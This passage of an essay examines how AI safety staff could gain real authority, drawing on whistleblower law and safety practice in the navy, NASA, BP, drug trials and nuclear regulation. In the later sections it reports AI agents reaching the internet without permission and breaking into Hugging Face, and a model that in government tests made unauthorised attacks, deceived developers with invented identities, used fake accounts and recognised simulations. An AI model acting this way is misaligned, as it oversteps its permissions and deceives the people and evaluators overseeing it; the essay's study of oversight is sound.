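The end of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements removed one obstacle to former staff speaking openly, but statements from before May 2024 need particular care. The newsletter *Obsolete* reports that OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019. Someone who left quietly in those years may have had no complaint, or may have kept silent because a large part of their savings was at stake, and the record doesn't show which.

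In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it mainly covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

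California's SB 53 partly filled this gap in 2026. It protects certain employees who report a violation of the statute or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and regularly tell their officers and directors what they learn.

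But the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone with Coxon's job might not qualify, although other California laws protect any employee who reports a violation of law to the government. The new provision also does not cover giving confidential information to an outside research group or a journalist. An employee who trusts neither her managers nor the government's technical knowledge may therefore be unable to safely show her evidence to the people best able to understand it.

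### The people who do not speak

Even if everyone were free to talk, public accounts would overrepresent the disputes that safety staff lose. Suppose safety staff have 1,000 disputes with product teams and win 600 of them. They eventually speak publicly about one in ten defeats but only one in a hundred victories, because those who win still have their jobs and don't want to embarrass a colleague. The public then hears about 40 defeats and six victories, so defeats make up 87% of the known cases even though staff won 60% of the disputes.

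Other pressures have the opposite effect. Some people who lose disputes over safety keep quiet to protect their careers or investments. Obsolete suggests that departing employees who think the company can still improve may also avoid harsh criticism, so as not to discourage other careful people from joining. This might apply to Brundage. Companies also publicise the times they held a model back. Nobody has the figures needed to work out which bias is larger.

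Critics of former employees sometimes question their financial motives. Some readers of Robinson's essay about leaving OpenAI wanted every such essay to disclose how much equity the writer held and had sold. Disclosure would help, but it wouldn't show which way the money had influenced the writer. Someone who has sold enough shares can be honest without worrying about money, while someone who still holds shares loses money if his criticism is effective. Robinson also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, which helps explain why his essay was widely read but is no reason to doubt his description of the work.

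Current employees who speak publicly are especially useful sources, and a few did so in response to Coxon. Hubinger and at least one colleague agreed with him while still working at Anthropic, and they seem to have felt able to say so under their own names. That counts against the idea that the company silences everyone who is worried. However, they weren't contradicting their chief executive, who also agreed with Coxon, and agreeing that AI is dangerous is much less risky than saying publicly that a particular launch should not have gone ahead.

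## What has given safety staff real authority in other industries, and would it work in AI?

An employee who objects to a launch at an AI developer usually has to rely on persuasion. Some older industries have made raising such objections part of someone's job and given those objections formal weight. A manager may need an engineer's signature before departing from a standard, a rig worker may have the right to halt a job, and a committee of outsiders may be able to recommend stopping a drug trial.

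### Engineers outside the business line

A technical authority is an engineer outside the business line whose approval a manager needs before departing from a standard. The manager can argue for the cheaper option but cannot approve the exception himself. Under this rule, John Guide would have needed someone else's agreement to use six centralizers at Macondo.

The US Navy has one of the longest records with this arrangement. It set up a programme called SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Departures from the requirements that keep a submarine's hull watertight now need approval from engineers who aren't responsible for the submarine's cost or schedule. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more since then, but it has lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968. According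 to Kroll and colleagues, the Navy had cut safety work from the Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service faster. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE doesn't account for the whole decline in losses.

NASA adopted a technical authority after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned parts of the fuel tank that could shed foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not take their objection further because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely in July. The two officials did not have real authority over that launch, but Griffin knew about their objection and had to overrule it personally. Before Challenger's launch, NASA's senior officials had not known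 about the objections to it.

After Macondo, BP stopped making its safety experts answer to commercial managers. Hopkins writes in *Why 'safety cultures' don't work* that those experts were now heard "loud and clear" in the boardroom. In September 2010 the company created a central safety organisation under Mark Bly, who reported directly to the chief executive, Bob Dudley (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). A BP spokesman told Claims Journal that Bly would be more powerful than earlier safety chiefs because his representatives in each business could intervene. Ray Dempsey, a BP vice president, told Congress that these representatives could intervene in both operational and technical decisions (Dempsey, 2011, in *Oversight Hearing on the "BOEMRE/U.S. Coast Guard Joint Investigation Team Report"*).

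Some evidence suggests that BP's decisions changed. IndustryWeek's *BP Refines Post-Spill Drilling Strategy* reports that Dudley described shutting down a field in Azerbaijan because its firefighting water system was inadequate, and stopping production on another platform. Both decisions cost money. But the examples come from BP, less than a year after the blowout, and Hopkins himself notes that companies are often very good in the years after an accident. It is also unclear whether Bly's staff had to overrule anyone. Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Bly was an insider who had run BP's exploration and production in the Gulf of Mexico in 2007.

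On 20 September 2022, a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, started a fire that killed two workers at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio. Hart Energy (2023) reported that supervisors had shut down parts of the plant after a spill that morning but kept a nearby processing tower running. Control room staff faced more than 3,700 alarms in 12 hours, according to Insurance Journal (2024). BP's central safety organisation did not stop the people running the plant from making the fatal decision to keep operating. One accident can't show that the reorganisation failed, because nobody can count the accidents it prevented.

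### The right to stop a job

Stop-work authority is a worker's recognised right to halt a job they believe is unsafe. The US Chemical Safety Board found that nobody at the Toledo refinery had used it, or any other means, to shut the refinery down in time. The refinery's next owner wrote a stop-work procedure with help from union representatives, and included examples of abnormal situations in which staff should consider using it (CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025-44*, 2025).

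After Macondo, American regulations required offshore operators to give everyone on a rig the right to stop work. Operators must also name a person with "ultimate work authority", who decides when the danger has passed and work can resume, even if the worker who stopped the job disagrees.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) calls the right to stop work a weak substitute for involving workers in planning. The Deepwater Horizon's crew already had that right, but their supervisors worried that the crew did not always recognise major hazards. "They don't know what they don't know," one person said. During the pressure test, the crew had no reason to stop work if they believed Anderson's explanation.

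The American rule also requires workers to stop dangerous work, so a company can later blame them for failing to. Britain and Norway do not require this of the safety representatives workers elect, and in Norway a representative who stops a job is not liable for the employer's losses.

Employees often don't use their right to stop unsafe work. In 2010 a training consultancy surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011) reports that 97% worked for companies that let them stop unsafe work, but that they stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. About a quarter said that when they kept quiet, it was usually because the other person would become defensive or angry, and a fifth said it was because speaking up would make no difference. These figures are rough, because the consultancy sells training in how to intervene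 and employees may overstate how often they stepped in.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports a three-month study of a water utility in which a researcher went out with six repair crews. On more than half the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job. A safety checklist led to only one of those stops, on a job beside a railway that needed an observer. Crews usually stopped so they could hand the job to another crew with better tools or more people. Dispatchers expected this and didn't ask for a justification. When a job was urgent and nobody else was available, the crew carried on.

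The survey was about confronting a colleague, while the repair crews were choosing the best way to do a job. An engineer on call at an AI developer may likewise find it much easier to pause a test if it can resume the next morning on an isolated system. If pausing means accusing a colleague of recklessness, or missing a launch date the chief executive has announced, a written right to stop probably won't help much.

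### Outsiders who watch a drug trial

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor the company's staff know who is getting the drug and who a placebo, but a monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians sees the results as they come in. The committee can recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The company formally makes the decision, but it would struggle to explain to regulators, doctors and courts why it had ignored a warning that patients were dying.

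By 2006 Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, a heart drug, and was testing it in 15,000 patients. In early December the committee monitoring the trial reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among the others, and recommended stopping. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a gap at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Pfizer immediately stopped the trial and abandoned the drug, which its chief executive had praised to investors days earlier.

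This is unusually good evidence of real authority, because outsiders stopped something the company plainly wanted. The trial's rules kept the results from Pfizer's executives, so they could not spend months explaining away an early warning. Committees also usually agree in advance how large a difference should make them consider stopping a trial.

But the company normally chooses and pays the committee's members, and the committee can judge only the evidence the trial produces. The committee for Merck's Vioxx trial saw more heart trouble among patients on the drug and let the trial continue. Most committee discussions also stay confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often companies resist recommendations or committees hesitate to make them.

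### A named person for drug safety

The European Union requires every company that sells medicines there to have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of a drug's harms. This person must live and work in the EU or a few associated countries, oversee the company's safety monitoring and answer regulators' questions at any time. The company must give them enough authority to influence how that monitoring works. Regulators therefore know whom to ask, and a qualified person who hides a problem risks their own career. But the law does not let the qualified person take a drug off the market.

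There is little evidence that these officers change decisions. Every company must have one, so researchers can't compare companies with and without them, and there is little public record when an officer persuades managers to add a warning. In 2012 British inspectors found that the Swiss drug company Roche, despite having the legally required officer, had failed to assess about 80,000 reports from a programme for American patients, including about 15,000 reports of deaths. Regulators later concluded that the missing reports did not change the balance of benefits and risks for any of the drugs.

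EU law requires an official called a "qualified person" to certify each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. That official can refuse, but is checking the batch against agreed specifications, such as those for purity and strength. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve far broader judgments, and the company can change the officer's job.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

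A technical authority needs a standard to enforce. Navy engineers can test a weld against a known strength, but nobody has an equally good measure of whether an AI model would deceive its users. A specialist who withheld approval because of concerns about deception would often be relying on opinion, and an executive could reasonably disagree.

AI also has few past disasters to learn from. Pfizer's committee could compare 133 deaths, but the worst AI accidents might happen only once, with no earlier cases to count. A monitoring committee would therefore suit common harms, such as a chatbot that encourages delusions, better than rare catastrophes. It could follow a staged release in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one, and recommend withdrawing the new model before the product team sees how much users like it.

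Hopkins wants safety specialists to report to the top of the company. That helps most when the chief executive answers to someone else. BP's directors could dismiss Dudley, but a specialist who reports to Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk has nobody higher to appeal to. A founder's control could also help safety, since investors can't dismiss Zuckerberg for delaying a model. But under such control, the specialist's influence depends even more on one person's opinions.

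AI safety staff can quit more easily than most rig workers. Kroll and colleagues note that leading AI experts can choose among employers and do leave companies they think are not serious about safety. But many of them own shares in their employer. If a delay would lower a company's value by 2%, a specialist with $5 million in shares who recommends it stands to lose $100,000. Trial committees usually exclude people with a large financial stake in the result. An AI developer could pay its safety reviewers only in cash, though it might struggle to hire them while their colleagues were getting rich.

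Finally, AI developers write most of their own safety tests. Drug companies design their trials too, but they normally choose the main measurements before they see results, and the FDA reviews the plans. An AI developer can change a test after a model does badly, sometimes for good reasons, and the same team may write, run and interpret the test. The results are even harder to trust when a model recognises that it is being tested.

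### What the older industries can still teach

Kroll and colleagues deny that AI is too new for these lessons, and take one of their main examples from the technology industry. Companies that run large online services employ site reliability engineers to keep them running, and give each service an error budget, which is an agreed amount of failure. A service meant to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up its budget, the product team may have to stop launching features until the service becomes more reliable. Executives can often override the rule, but they have to explain why afterwards in a written review.

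The reliability engineers don't have to win a new argument before each launch, because executives have already agreed how much failure is too much. Kroll and colleagues think many AI safety reviews lack such an agreement. Staff may be free to raise concerns, but the company has not promised to act on them. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule that halts new internal deployments after a set number of serious incidents involving its agents. But staff might then report fewer incidents. Error budgets also work partly because outages cost companies money, as the researchers concede, whereas a developer can profit from a model that is dangerous to other people.

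They also warn that appointing an official critic is not enough. In experiments where one person played devil's advocate, the dissent had little effect when everyone knew it was an exercise. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. Their argument covers only AI systems already in use, because they reject speculation about disasters from future AI. It therefore offers little reassurance to someone like Evan Hubinger, who worries about superintelligence.

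Hopkins has a good proposal for industries with few past accidents to learn from: study events that come well before an accident. Two large aircraft almost never collide, but air traffic controllers record and investigate every case in which planes come closer than the required distance, even if they are more than a mile apart. He wants drillers to treat oil or gas entering a well just as seriously, and to measure how long the crew takes to notice. OpenAI had an event of this kind in May 2026, when staff saw an agent reaching the internet without permission, nearly two months before agents broke into Hugging Face.

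David Robinson's proposal to run AI companies more like nuclear plants could only partly work. Nuclear engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how a frontier model can, so developers couldn't copy the technical rules. But some of the organisational rules don't depend on that knowledge. American regulations require the staff who check a nuclear plant's quality to be independent enough from cost and schedule to identify problems, and government inspectors work at every plant. The owner also needs a licence to operate the reactor, not just to sell its electricity. A similar licence for AI could cover internal use, where OpenAI's agents did their damage. Approval of public releases would not cover it.

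### Should the state decide?

A company can usually undo its own safety arrangements. BP broke up Amoco's central safety organisation after the two companies merged, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Jackson therefore argues that governments should assess models and decide which are safe enough to release. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, some of its customers promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expects some rivals to take advantage of such delays even if OpenAI keeps behaving well.

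He also cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. On 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. It often seemed to identify the setting as a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Under a licensing system, a regulator could have had these results before deciding whether to allow the launch.

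The institute's work is evidence that a government can employ capable testers, but many regulators lack them. Oil Change International's *A Failure of Management* quotes the presidential commission on Macondo, which found that regulators "lacked the authority, the necessary resources, and the technical expertise" to prevent the blowout. Hopkins thinks that regulators need to match the best minds in the industry and that American offshore regulators still did not four years after the blowout. AI companies can also outbid governments for the few people who understand their models.

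Delay is another serious objection. The FDA aims to review most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A ten-month review would hold up safer replacements along with dangerous models. A 30-day deadline would fix that, but government testers might be as rushed as the OpenAI staff who had about a week to test GPT-4o.

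Officials can also misuse the power to approve a product. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the FDA, which wanted to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge reversed the decision in 2013 and called it politically motivated. He could do so because the law set standards for such decisions. The officials who intervened in AI releases in June 2026 had no comparable published standard, so a developer would find it hard to show that they were punishing a critic or helping a rival.

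Regulators can give way to commercial pressure too. In late 2001 staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection, then let it run for almost seven more weeks. After it shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay.

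The state could instead decide only the disputed cases. Workers on Canadian offshore installations can refuse a task they believe is dangerous. C-NLOER's *Work Refusals* explains that if the employer and a joint safety committee can't settle the matter, an officer of the regulator investigates and can order a solution. The worker can keep refusing until then. California requires refineries to give a qualified operator in charge of a unit the authority to shut it down because of a safety hazard, according to the National Academies' *Current Systems for Worker Responses to Unsafe Conditions, Worker Interventions, and Reporting* (2018).

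An AI version could let a designated safety specialist refer a launch, or a risky internal test, to an outside officer and keep it on hold until the officer ruled. The government would need far fewer experts than licensing every model would require, and a specialist could win without persuading the chief executive. The officer would still have to understand the evidence and decide within days. Somebody inside the company would also have to object, and nobody did when BP's team cancelled the cement log.
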